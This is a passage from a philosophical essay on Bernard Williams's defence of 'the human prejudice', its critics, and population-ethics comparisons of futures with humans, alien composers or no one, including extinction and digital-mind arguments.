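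Humans have languages, literatures and technologies that build on earlier ones. Williams can't see how this gives a further reason for eating pigs or spraying insects, unless it is simply better for culture and technology to flourish than for the things other species do to flourish. He says that if anything in evolution is spectacular, it is how insects have multiplied and diversified. Calling one kind of flourishing "simply better" relies on the cosmic scale again.

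Singer would replace "human" with a set of mental capacities. He thinks killing a human is usually especially serious because the victim is a person, meaning a being aware of itself as existing over time. Each individual has to meet this standard separately, so an embryo doesn't meet it and someone with very severe dementia may no longer meet it. Williams asks why these capacities should matter morally if being human doesn't. If they matter because we esteem them, he replies, we also esteem being human. He thinks those who say instead that the world is simply better for containing them are imagining that self-awareness and rationality are being "cheered on by the universe".

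The same question applies to anyone who hopes that intelligence will spread through the galaxy, whichever species has it. Such a person no longer favours her own species, but she still favours one of its most striking talents. Another species, if it could form such hopes, might want its own talent to spread instead.

The question is a weaker challenge to the value of sentience than to the value of reasoning. Utilitarians such as Singer ultimately care about experiences, and they value personhood largely because of what persons can experience. According to BioEdge (2025), the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that little besides intuition supports drawing a moral line between beings that feel and beings that don't. That may be so, but an animal in pain dislikes it too, so the pain matters to the animal even if it doesn't matter to humans or from any wider point of view. A being could reason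 well, however, without anything mattering to it.

### Is it a prejudice?

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu wrote the most detailed reply to Williams, which Grau (2016) quotes at length and tries to rebut in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Savulescu points out that racists don't have to rationalise their prejudice. They could stop talking about intelligence and simply say that white people matter more to them. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have usually worked, not how they must work.

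This is a fair reading of Williams, who does concede that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference. But Savulescu is right about what follows. A racist who dropped all the false biology and kept the preference would be no better for it. If species loyalty is more respectable than racial loyalty, it must be for some other reason.

*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* reports that Kagan thinks a view is a prejudice when someone holds it on evidence that she would reject as inadequate in other matters. By this standard, a person who generally trusts her moral intuitions, and who has an intuition that human pain counts for more, isn't prejudiced. The paper instead treats a belief as prejudiced if the believer is irrational, ignores relevant evidence and has bad intentions. It then points to the many capable, well-informed and sincere philosophers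 on each side of the debate. Philosophers who regard their opponents as equals in these respects can't consistently accuse them of prejudice.

Both arguments defend the people who hold the view more than the view itself. The second does so explicitly and isn't meant to show that speciesism is true. Sincere, careful people can still give weight to something that deserves none, as many thoughtful people once did when they wrote about women.

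Savulescu objects more directly that species is an arbitrary category. Belonging to one is a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, and neither seems like a reason to rescue someone. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much. Grau agrees, but says this is because the silicon people would still be human in the ordinary sense of the word, which is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it.

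People don't eat their dead. A theory that looks only at an individual's present capacities can't easily explain why, because the dead can't suffer, reason or object. Cora Diamond, an American philosopher who has defended Williams against his critics, thinks we learn what a human being is partly through this and other practices, such as naming babies and holding funerals. She therefore thinks it is backwards to ask which biological property justifies them. Jeff McMahan, another of Williams's critics, accepts that his own approach has trouble explaining these practices, but wonders whether that counts against the approach or the practices.

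Grau and Diamond do answer the charge that people are attached to a genetic code, but their answer makes the boundary of "human" less sharp. If silicon neighbours count because they have lived among us and shared our lives, other unusual beings might come to count in the same way, so species loyalty wouldn't make every non-biological descendant an outsider. A concept that explains why humans matter so much to each other also doesn't show that anyone else matters less, and the composers in Other, for example, may have funerals of their own.

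Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, vary Williams's fire example to test how much weight being human should carry. If the people in the building are permanently unconscious, the case for mobilising every available fire engine becomes far less compelling. They then imagine a permanently unconscious human in one room and a kind extraterrestrial, with all the capacities of a person, in another. There is time to save only one, and they think the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is also a fully conscious person, it seems plausible that the rescuer may choose the human, but her reason for doing so is weak and counts only once she has met her more demanding duties to persons of any kind.

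These cases suggest that the original fire example misled Williams a little. Most of our alarm seems to come from assuming that the people inside are conscious and want to live.

McMahan was Williams's doctoral student and a vegetarian, and for years he assumed that his supervisor must have good arguments for eating meat. In *Bernard Williams*, he recalls finding Williams's lecture a profound disappointment, or perhaps, given his own views, a great relief. He grants that special ties can strengthen our reasons to help. A parent has more reason to rescue their own child than a stranger, but their reason not to kill a stranger is not much weaker than their reason not to kill their child. McMahan thinks that sharing a species is a very weak tie, at the opposite end of the scale from being someone's parent.

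His distinction between helping and harming holds up well, even if the tie is stronger than he thinks. The human captain from the first section may give her medicine to the human settlement, but it doesn't follow that she may rob the other settlement to get more.

Williams had another reason for separating speciesism from racism. With animals, he says, the only question for us is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back or demand a justification. A man who thought about women that way would already be prejudiced. But the composers could read our philosophy and write a reply, so even if this point helps excuse our treatment of sheep, it doesn't excuse contempt for their civilisation. Williams recognises this, and says that intelligent visitors would raise an altogether new sort of question.

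### Reasons that don't depend on desires

Savulescu also disagrees with Williams on a deeper point, holding that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Williams denied that such reasons exist. He thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motivations could lead her to do it. Savulescu thinks this has appalling results, since parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them.

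Grau replies that Savulescu makes the view cruder than it is. Williams counts loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as motivations, along with desires, and he allows imagination and reflection to change them. A cold father who values being a decent man may well be able to come to care about his daughter this way. But there could be a father with no motivation that would lead him to care, and Williams would have to say that this man has no reason to help his daughter when she screams, which Savulescu can reasonably find incredible.

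But Grau has another reply, and it succeeds. Even if Savulescu is right that some reasons don't depend on anyone's motivations, parents could have such a reason to favour their children, and humans could have one to care about humanity. Proving that objective reasons exist wouldn't show which ones they are, so it wouldn't settle the dispute between Singer and Williams.

### The observer who feels everything

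Many utilitarians explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about everyone's experiences and favours nobody. Humans care most about what is near them or like them, and the observer is supposed to correct for this.

Williams asks us to take seriously the figure of an observer who wants less suffering. One result is that we would have to police wild animals, because they hurt each other constantly and the observer would notice this as much as anything humans do. Utilitarians usually reply that there are better uses for our time. Williams finds this reply feeble, because he thinks the whole idea of policing animals misrepresents our relations to nature.

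Williams then asks what it would be like to take on all the suffering in the world as vividly as one's own, even for a few seconds. He calls it "an unendurable nightmare" and says that anyone who acted on such an experience would destroy the planet if they could, along with any similar inhabited planets. He concludes that our limited sympathy is a condition of our sanity, not a defect that a better observer would correct. In his view, we can and should extend our sympathy to animals, but we do so as humans, and he notes that the dictionary's word for such concern is "humane".

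Singer and Savulescu make the same objection. An observer who minds only suffering suits a negative utilitarian, who wants to minimise suffering and gives happiness no weight. Singer has never been a negative utilitarian, so his observer would also share the enjoyment of every joke, meal and love affair. He thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect that observer to choose destruction.

Grau doubts that the pleasures would help. He recalls *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would make everyone happy at last if it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he wouldn't. A sane and decent person who felt all the agony in the world might react the same way, no matter how much joy came with it.

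That is probably true of such a person, but it is better evidence about human endurance than about the world. A surgeon who felt every patient's pain couldn't operate, but we wouldn't conclude that the operations did more harm than good. Singer is right that Williams hasn't shown that an impartial assessment would favour destroying everything. What it would favour depends on how much happiness and suffering there is and how they should be weighed against each other.

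An impartial view also doesn't need the observer, because its claim that equal interests count equally could be true even if no mind could take in all those interests at once. Kahane similarly argues that each instance of pain on Earth is bad, even though nobody could care about each one. Williams shows that nobody could live by feeling everything equally, but it doesn't follow that some things matter less.

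### The benevolent managers

Williams ends by imagining visitors from space who pose harder ethical questions than the monsters or adorable aliens of most films. Some are kind but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live quite closely with us. Others are pleasant enough to look at, reasonable and benevolent, and have run peaceful societies far more successfully than humans have. They have learned that too much pride in one's species or culture leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

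Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would call on others to stand up for human beings out of loyalty to their species, and he thinks this would be a real ethical appeal, like an appeal to defend Basque culture. He believes people already have the concept of species loyalty and rely on it whenever they give humans special consideration, though they never need to spell it out because no other species on Earth could use it. He acknowledges that lies and violence often go with group loyalty.

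Williams then supposes that the visitors study our history and decide that our prejudices can't be cured, and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He doesn't say that wise aliens would think this. But if they did, a person who had given up every specifically human loyalty might have to agree with them, and might suspect that any reluctance was another self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

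Singer's answer, which Grau admires for its candour, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide that humanity should be removed. But if one did, and removing humanity really were the only way to prevent much greater misery and injustice, he thinks we should overcome the tribal instinct and accept the decision.

Savulescu says humans could resist out of self-interest, which can give people reasons that compete with morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject. Williams wanted to know whether someone with impartial principles could say that resistance was right, and Savulescu seems to answer that it might only be understandable. Savulescu also accepts that beings with greater mental capacities could have a stronger right to live, and that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives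 instead of continuing the human line.

Grau's objection to Savulescu is sound, but Williams leaves out an option. An impartial person need not think that any action is permissible if it produces enough good. She may believe that nobody should kill an innocent being for the general benefit, and apply that rule to humans, aliens and everyone else. She can then resist the alien managers without special loyalty to her species, and she would defend the aliens just as firmly if humans planned to remove them. Williams's dilemma is a serious problem for impartialists who think we must always bring about the best outcome, but much less of one for other impartialists.

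A duty to respect superior beings doesn't imply a duty to create them. If the managers existed and had stronger claims than ours, we might owe them a great deal. But that wouldn't mean we owed anything to managers who had never existed, and we could avoid the burden by not creating any.

*In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) also takes Williams's side, and tries to explain why his view looks so misguided to people who want to enhance human beings. Grau attributes the disagreement to different sensibilities. Williams's opponents will revise almost any attachment that a good theory can't justify, while his defenders trust some attachments more than the theory. When Williams describes a conclusion he considers crazy, his opponents often accept it.

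In Other, no one has to choose a side, because the composers arrive long after the last human has died and the resisters would have no threat to oppose.

### Good for some creature

Williams writes as though giving up the cosmic point of view leaves only the human one, but he does mention that we might meet creatures whose view of us we could respect. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, finds nonhuman points of view in the animals already around us. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues that value is "tethered" to creatures, meaning that everything good must be good for someone, and that this someone can be any creature for whom things can go well or badly.

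On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether humans are more important than other animals, because anything important is important to someone. A person's life is very important to that person, as a rabbit's is to the rabbit, and there is no standpoint outside both from which to rank them. Korsgaard and Williams agree up to this point.

She then asks why I should care about what is good for the rabbit. When I pursue something that is good for me, such as relief from a headache, I treat it as worth pursuing and expect others to take it into account. I take it to matter simply because I am a creature for whom things can be good or bad. The rabbit is such a creature too, so I can't consistently deny that what is good for it matters. Korsgaard thinks that only rational beings can reason in this way and bind themselves by the result, but that in doing so they commit themselves to the value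 of all creatures with a good of their own, including those that can't reason.

Someone could resist the last step by saying that my headache matters to me because it is mine, and that I never claimed more than that. Williams would probably have sympathised. But the first part of Korsgaard's view doesn't depend on this step, since pain is bad for the rabbit even if I have no duty to it.

Her view also gives definite answers about some of the earlier cases. If Moore's beautiful world contains no creatures, it is good for nobody and so isn't good. The music in Other is good for its composers, even without a human or cosmic audience. In Silent, a machine can be in good or bad repair, but if nothing is ever good or bad from its own point of view, its repair has no more final value than a car's.

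Comparing Other with Empty is more difficult. Like a defender of the person-affecting view, Korsgaard can ask for whom Other is better. She also doubts that we can add up what is good for different creatures, because nobody enjoys the total. Kahane, however, says that even if things are good or bad only for persons and other sentient beings, we can still compare how much difference those things make overall. Giving up the universe's point of view doesn't settle whether a universe with happy creatures is better than one without any. That depends on whether we can compare a life with no life at all, and whether we can add up the goods of separate lives.

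### Where valuing comes from and what it is about

O'Neill's distinction between the source of value and its object implies that humans could be the source of all valuing without being the only things that are valuable. For example, humans can value composers who will never benefit any human.

Kahane adds that things don't lose their value beyond the Earth's atmosphere. People who think beauty comes from human responses still find the stars beautiful. But he finds it odd to say that a prehistoric mammal's agony was bad because of attitudes humans formed millions of years later. Anti-realists, who deny that value is independent of what valuers care about, usually reply that they condemn the agony by their present standards, which don't require that a human was alive at the time. They can also say that agony would still be bad if everyone came to enjoy causing it. A realist will think this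 only restates their present disapproval. Korsgaard's simpler answer is that the agony was bad for the mammal.

Where value comes from and how widely it extends are therefore separate questions. Richard Hare thought that moral judgments are a kind of prescription, closer to commands than to reports of fact, yet he reasoned his way to utilitarianism, which counts everyone's interests equally. Realists, in contrast, can hold that some objective reasons are partial. Both captains in the medicine case could then be following a single true rule, to look after one's own kind, just as two people who keep different promises follow the same rule about promises.

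| | Impartial values | Species-relative values |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | It is a fact that equal goods count equally, whoever has them (Sidgwick). | It is a fact that members of each species have special reason to care for their own, as parents may have for their children. |
| Anti-realism | Value comes from what valuers care about or prescribe, and they can extend it equally to everyone (Hare). | Value comes from what valuers care about, and humans care especially about humans (Williams). |

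Each of these positions is coherent, and none implies that only humans matter. Even the person in the last box can care about the composers, though she cares more about her own species. To get to the benefit claim, she would need to add that humans do, or should, care only about what benefits them. Williams never says this. He regards concern for animal suffering as part of a humane outlook, and he doesn't think that concern has to benefit humans.

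Suppose that the last woman on Earth learns, on her deathbed, that the composers will one day exist. She is glad, even though no human will ever hear their music. Williams's argument doesn't make her gladness a mistake, because he ties value to what humans value, not to what benefits them. But he can't assure her, as Sidgwick could, that anyone who felt differently would be wrong. If a surviving man didn't care about the news, Williams would have to start with something the man already cared about, perhaps the pleasure he once took in other people's children, and try to persuade him from there to care about the composers.

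## Comparing populations of humans and other minds

Korsgaard doubts that anyone can add up what is good for different creatures. Population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes with different numbers of beings, mostly assumes that we can. Its theories differ on how to add, and a worked example shows how much the rankings depend on the method.

Suppose that Human will contain 10 billion more lives, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. Other will contain 100 billion lives at 60, and Empty will contain none. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the being who lives it, and a life below zero isn't worth living. The people alive today fare equally well in all three futures. These figures are assumptions, because nobody knows how to measure a composer's welfare and a human's in the same units.

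### Five ways to do the sum

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of every individual's welfare. On the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of individuals.

On a critical-level view, we subtract a threshold, c, from each individual's welfare, u, and add up the results, so the value of an outcome is Σ(u − c). Adding a life with welfare c makes the outcome neither better nor worse, while adding a life below c makes it worse, even if that life is good for the being who lives it. When c is zero, this is the same as the total view.

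A species-weighted total counts human welfare in full and multiplies nonhuman welfare by a number, w. The value is Σu for the humans plus w × Σu for the nonhumans. If w is 1, species makes no difference, and if w is 0, only human welfare counts.

On a person-affecting view, we can score outcomes only relative to each other. To compare two outcomes, we add up what each individual who exists in both would gain or lose: Σ(u in one outcome − u in the other). Only people alive today exist in more than one of the three futures, and they neither gain nor lose, so every comparison comes to zero.

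| View | Human | Other | Empty | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 6 trillion | 0 | Other, Human, Empty |
| Average | 50 | 60 | No average | Other, Human |
| Critical level, c = 55 | −50 billion | 500 billion | 0 | Other, Empty, Human |
| Critical level, c = 65 | −150 billion | −500 billion | 0 | Empty, Human, Other |
| Species-weighted, w = 1/20 | 500 billion | 300 billion | 0 | Human, Other, Empty |
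| Person-affecting | – | – | – | None above another |

Human ranks first only in the species-weighted row. No value of c would put it first, because it overtakes Other only when c is above about 61, and at that point both have negative scores and rank below Empty. With these populations, ranking Human first requires counting something besides how many lives there are and how well they go.

### Numbers against quality

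On the total view, Other scores twelve times as high as Human, mostly because its population is larger. Even if each composer had a welfare of only 6, Other's total would be 600 billion, compared with 500 billion for Human.

Derek Parfit showed that on the total view, however good the lives in a population are, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. He called this the repugnant conclusion. He first imagined people who never suffer but have nothing except muzak and potatoes, and later suggested lizards basking in the sun. The contented grazing animals from the earlier thought experiment are another example. If each has a welfare of 0.01, then 600 trillion of them have the same total welfare as Other, and on this view adding one more makes their planet better than the civilisation of composers.

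Mogensen points out that humanity may actually face a choice like this. Populations of land vertebrates have declined by an average of 28 per cent over about forty years, largely because of people. If those animals' lives are slightly worth living, the total view might favour a planet with far more of them and no humans.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to represent welfare as a pair of numbers. The first measures higher goods such as art and understanding, and the second measures simple pleasures and pains. When we compare two populations, the second number matters only if their totals for the first are equal. The grazing animals have no higher goods, so however many there are, their total ranks below the composers'. But this view gives no reason to rank Human above Other, since the composers have higher goods too. It also implies that one life with enough higher goods can outweigh any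 number of lives that contain only pain. Mogensen thinks this might be tolerable for broiler chickens, if their lives fall just short of being worth living. It is much harder to accept for the animals with the parasite.

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it makes the value of a future depend on beings who have nothing to do with it. Suppose a trillion happy aliens with an average welfare of 65 live elsewhere in the universe, and we include them in the average. The universal average is then 65 in Empty, about 64.9 in Human and about 64.5 in Other, so Empty is now best and Other is worst. Mogensen explains that when the outside population is very large, the average view ranks futures roughly as a critical-level view does with c set at that population's average welfare.

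On the average view, if existing beings are unhappy enough, adding people whose lives aren't worth living can be an improvement. Parfit imagined a hell whose inhabitants could have children who would suffer slightly less than they do. The average view implies that they would improve things by having the children. Wild animals make up most of the beings that have ever lived on Earth. If their lives have been bad on average, the view could also imply that it would be better for humanity to continue, even if future human lives weren't worth living.

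### A threshold for good lives

In both critical-level rows, Human is worse than Empty, even though each human life, at 50, is good for the person who lives it. Raising c from 55 to 65 moves Other from first place to last, because the threshold rises above the composers' level and each additional composer then makes Other worse.

One reason to want a positive threshold is that it blocks the repugnant conclusion, because adding lives barely worth living makes an outcome worse. Another is that it favours long lives over short ones, so that one life with a welfare of 10 is better than two lives with 5 each. But most wild animals die young. Even if their lives are slightly good, they probably fall below any threshold high enough to block the repugnant conclusion, so on this view the world would be better without nearly all of these animals.

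The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed that the threshold c should differ between species and be zero for creatures that live only in the present. Mogensen objects that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, since a large enough population of barely contented ants would then be better than any given number of flourishing humans.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, gives another reason to reject thresholds: they lead to "sadistic conclusions". In the example above, with c at 65, adding the composers lowers the value of the universe by 500 billion. Adding a billion beings in torment, each with a welfare of −100, lowers it by only 165 billion. So the view implies that adding a billion tormented minds would be better than adding a hundred billion happy ones.

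### Counting other species for less

Human has a higher species-weighted total than Other only if w is below 1/12, because a twelfth of 6 trillion is 500 billion. That is a severe discount: with w at 1/20, a doctor who could cure either one human's headache or nineteen composers' equally bad headaches should cure the human's. A person who favours her own species by two to one would set w at 1/2, and Other's total would still be much higher, at 3 trillion.

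It is also hard to justify so low a number. Some philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, think that moral status comes in degrees, so that the same benefit matters more when it goes to a being of higher status. But if status depends on mental capacities, the composers may well have as much of it as humans do. A defender of the discount also can't say that the composers feel less, because their score of 60 already reflects how much they feel. The only remaining reason for the discount is that they aren't human. The composers could apply the same rule in reverse, dividing human welfare by twenty, and each species would then conclude that its own survival was best. That is coherent if the weights represent what each species has reason to care about, but the two species can't both be right about which future makes the universe better.

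Small differences in weighting can matter even among animals from Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours spreads through space and takes wild animals with it. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, happy humans dominated the sum and the future was good overall. It was bad when they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then dominated. A brain with ten thousand times as many neurons counts ten thousand times as much under the first rule but only a hundred times as much under the second. They had little confidence in several of the model's other assumptions, and changing those could reverse the result again.

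Someone who wants to rank Human first without discounting anybody could add a bonus for the existence of humanity. Johann Frick, for example, holds that humanity has final value. In the worked example, the bonus would have to exceed 5.5 trillion, eleven times the total welfare of the humans in Human.

Fanciullo argues that any such bonus faces a problem. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be better than an endless future in which every life is miserable, so the bonus can't be unlimited. Fanciullo then imagines a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, and improves the lives one at a time until all of them are just barely worth living. If the bonus is worth anything, humanity's survival should become better than extinction while bad lives still outweigh good ones. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks defenders of the bonus can avoid it only by placing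 arbitrary limits on when the bonus counts. They might reasonably accept the result for small deficits, since many people think great art can be worth some unhappiness, but accepting it for a deficit anywhere near 5.5 trillion is much less reasonable.

### Trillions of people and 10^58 minds

The populations in the example are tiny compared with those in some arguments for preventing extinction. According to Torres, the astronomer Carl Sagan was probably the first to estimate how many people extinction would prevent from living. Sagan assumed that humanity would last another 10 million years on Earth, with a constant population and an average lifespan of 100 years. Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes, so with about 5 billion people alive at once, the total is 500 trillion.

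Bostrom's much larger figure comes from a passage in *Superintelligence* that the post *How big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces. He supposes that an advanced civilisation sends out probes at half the speed of light, and that a tenth of the stars they reach have planets that people could live on or make habitable. If each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century, that gives 10^16 lives per planet. Bostrom then replaces planets with artificial habitats, which can hold many more people. Finally, he replaces biological people with digital minds on computers powered by structures that capture most of a star's energy. The result is at least 10^58 human lives, assuming there are no other civilisations in the observable universe.

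To turn this into an amount of value, we need assumptions about ethics and the mind. The digital minds must be able to feel, or else the future is Silent on an enormous scale. Their lives must be good on average, because 10^58 bad lives would be a catastrophe of the same size, and Bostrom stresses that we must make sure their tears are "tears of joy". We must also be able to count them. One commenter on the post suggests that advanced beings might live in swarms with no clear individuals, and doubts that we can compare a future full of swarms with one full of people.

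Unlike the total view, a critical-level view holds that a happy life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive threshold. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future economy of minds copied from scanned human brains, in which most workers exist for minutes or hours to do a single task and then end. Mogensen suggests that such short lives would fall below any threshold high enough to block the repugnant conclusion. On a critical-level view with a threshold that high, a universe full of these workers would therefore be a disaster even if they were happy, and adding more of them would make it worse.

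Sagan's 500 trillion are people on Earth, whereas nearly all of Bostrom's 10^58 lives belong to digital minds. Sagan's figure is about one part in 2 × 10^43 of Bostrom's. The larger figure is therefore a poor argument for keeping *Homo sapiens* in particular. Someone who cares mainly about those 10^58 lives mainly wants a future much more like Other than like Human, and needs humans chiefly to get it started.

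### If others would fill the universe anyway

In a 2021 column for Common Dreams, Singer considers the thought that if humans don't populate the Milky Way, someone else surely will. An impartial person who believed this would have much less reason to regret human extinction.

Suppose humans vanish and alien civilisations eventually use a share, s, of the resources humans could have used. Let H be the value humans would have created with all of those resources, and A the value the aliens would create with all of them. The loss is then H − s × A. If H and A are both 100 and s is 0.8, the loss is 20. If the aliens' lives are half as good, so that A is 50, the loss is 60. If their lives are miserable, so that A is −50, the loss is 140, which is more than the 100 that would be lost if the universe stayed empty.

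Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, revisits Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys the whole human future. Tabarrok replies that if aliens are going to create that future value whatever humans do, there is little difference between the two wars, though this doesn't make the billions of deaths any less bad.

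It isn't clear whether another civilisation is coming. Singer recalls the physicist Enrico Fermi's question, "Where is everybody?", and the suggestion, based on a 2018 paper from the University of Oxford, that intelligent life is probably extremely rare. If so, s may be close to zero. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) suggests otherwise. It models "grabby" civilisations, which keep expanding and visibly change the regions they control. In the model, when a new one appears, others already hold on average between a third and a half of the universe. Humans don't see them because they expand so fast that they would nearly have arrived by the time they were visible from here. The model could explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe, but nobody has observed a grabby civilisation.

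Nobody knows A either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a human future would probably be better than an alien one by the values we would hold after careful reflection, because those values are likely to depend partly on human culture and brain structure. They conclude that people who are pessimistic about humanity's future have more reason to want humans to survive than they thought, since an alien future may be even worse. For optimists, the possibility of alien successors usually makes extinction somewhat less bad.

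That reasoning relies on the resemblance claim, and the composers could use the same reasoning to prefer themselves. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* gives considerations on both sides. Humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, so they may also be kinder than most intelligent species. But humans are probably biased towards valuing themselves. With so little evidence, an impartial person has no strong reason to expect A to be much lower than H.

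Impartial aliens could make the same comparison about humans. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes a civilisation that values lives for their own sake and has no bias against humans, but might still destroy humanity if it could support more lives with Earth's resources. The philosopher Derek Shiller has made a related case for replacing humans with artificial minds. On the total view, if Human and Other needed the same planet, choosing Other would raise the total by 5.5 trillion, and only a rule against killing or some further loss could count against it.

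### Is there any duty to create happy beings?

All of these large losses consist of happy lives that never begin. Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, but he saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy, because its effect would be so much smaller. In 1967 the philosopher Jan Narveson, also a utilitarian, denied that this universal refusal would be a crime. He held a person-affecting view and argued that if everyone freely chose to have no children, nobody would suffer, so humanity would have no duty to continue.

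Many people side with Narveson when they think about families. A couple who decide against a third child don't usually believe they have made the world worse by leaving out the child's happiness. But most people also think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the procreation asymmetry. On this view, adding a bad life makes the world worse, while adding a good one makes it neither better nor worse.

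The neutral half of the asymmetry is difficult to state. Suppose that Ines, the last human, has a welfare of 5, and that a single composer may or may not exist after her. If adding a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding a composer at 5 and adding a composer at 6 both result in a world exactly as good as one with Ines alone. The two composer worlds must then be equally good, yet the world with the composer at 6 is better for the composer and no worse for Ines.

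Defenders of neutrality usually respond that the larger world is neither better than the smaller one, nor worse, nor exactly as good. The philosopher John Broome found a problem with this too, which Mogensen sets out with numbers like these:

| World | Ines | The composer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B, since it has more welfare in total and shares it equally. Neutrality implies that B isn't worse than A, so C isn't worse than A either, because if it were, B would be even worse. But C differs from A only in that Ines has lost something and a supposedly neutral life has been added, so adding that life must have cancelled her loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy and takes it as a reason to give up the intuition. Others keep the intuition and deny that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall.

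Greedy neutrality can cancel good things as well. Suppose that Ines's welfare rises to 6 and the composer has a welfare of 1. A world in which both have 5 would be better than this one, but by neutrality it isn't better than A. So the world in which Ines gains can't be better than A either. If humanity's survival had some great value apart from anyone's welfare, the happy new lives that came with it might cancel that value in the same way.

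On the other hand, greediness blocks a common argument for extinction. If adding happy lives is neutral and adding miserable ones is bad, then any large future population seems worse than none, because it is bound to include some miserable people. That conclusion follows only if bad and neutral things always add up to something bad, which people who believe in neutrality already have good reason to deny.

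In a 2017 paper, Finneron-Burns uses Scanlon's contractualism to ask what would make it wrong to cause or allow human extinction. She considers four possible answers: extinction would prevent billions of people from existing, it would end rational life and civilisation, it might cause living people pain or early death, and it might cause them psychological harm, such as despair at having no future.

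She accepts only the physical and psychological harms to living people. On Scanlon's theory, an objection to a principle must come from an individual and concern how the principle affects that individual. Someone who never exists has no point of view from which to object. The end of civilisation gives a person an objection only if it makes that person's life worse, as it might for a historian who had hoped for readers. On this view, a freely chosen extinction therefore wrongs nobody.

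Contractualism also explains the asymmetry, because a child born into agony exists and can object, while a happy child who was never conceived can't. Likewise, if the last humans carelessly poison the seas from which the composers will later evolve, the composers could have a real complaint, but if they never evolve, none of them will exist to complain.

### Three verdicts on extinction

Torres adds a third family, pro-extinctionist views, to the equivalence and further-loss views. Nearly everyone agrees that a disaster gets worse as it kills more people, but the three families disagree about what changes when it kills everyone. On equivalence views, extinction adds nothing to the badness of the deaths. On further-loss views, it makes the disaster worse, perhaps enormously so. On pro-extinctionist views, it makes the disaster less bad, because the world is better with nobody left, however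 terrible the process of dying out.

Narveson and Finneron-Burns hold equivalence views, as does Torres, with some qualifications. The total view is usually a further-loss view. So are Jonas's view that moral responsibility must go on existing and the idea that extinction would interrupt unfinished business, such as the search for a complete scientific theory of the universe. Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear war, added that the dead would die a second time once nobody remembered them. New composers could finish the science, but they could remember people only if they found humanity's records.

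David Benatar, the best-known contemporary pro-extinctionist, argues that being born is always a harm. In his view, any pain in a life counts against starting it, while the absence of pleasure is no loss to someone who never exists. Mogensen finds a gap in this argument. Benatar allows that a life of mild pleasure without any pain would be no worse than never existing. But a life with a welfare of 5 in one period and −1 in the next seems better than a life with 1 in each, despite its pain. If so, it can't be worse than never existing, and Benatar's conclusion doesn't follow.

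Negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, also prefer Empty to any future that contains pain. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that they would have to welcome a weapon that killed all of humanity painlessly. But human extinction alone wouldn't satisfy them, because wild animals would still suffer. They would also have to hope that the composers never evolved. Most pro-extinctionists, including Benatar, reject killing and want people to stop having children.

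Torres's families describe what a view implies about a particular future, so the same formula can fall into different families. When c is zero, losing the 10 billion lives in Human is a further loss, but when c is 55, their absence is an improvement. The total view can also change families, depending on what follows humanity. It implies an enormous loss if humans vanish and leave nobody behind, but a gain for the universe if their disappearance makes room for Other.

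Vilaça (2026) responds to this classification in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, objecting that Torres never explains why these three positions are the main ones, and that Torres says philosophers lack a good framework without properly reviewing their work. The evidence for the second objection is weak, consisting largely of 259 and 174 results from two Google Scholar searches, some of which Vilaça concedes may be irrelevant. The first objection has a partial answer, because a world without humans must be worse than one with them, better, or neither. This gives the three positions a clear basis, although "neither" covers both people who think the two worlds are equally good and people who think they can't be compared.

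Vilaça is more persuasive about how Torres assigns views to the families. Torres's account of what transhumanists think, for instance, rests on two works by Bostrom. Torres also applies the label "digital eugenics" to a paper that Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza about artificial descendants. In that paper, Vilaça and Lavazza assume that human extinction is imminent and irreversible, and ask what could preserve some of humanity's value. They prefer successors to nothing (Other over Empty), but they don't imply that Other is better than Human.

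Sidgwick and Narveson could agree on the arithmetic in every row of the first table. Sidgwick would have to accept giving up the composers for a large enough herd of grazing animals, and Narveson would have to accept that a universe with the composers is no better than an empty one. If either of them found this unacceptable, he would have a reason to change his premise, but no formula could show that it was unacceptable. Mogensen finds it hard to be confident in any one theory, and compares what a range of them imply.

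## Reasons that come from belonging to humanity

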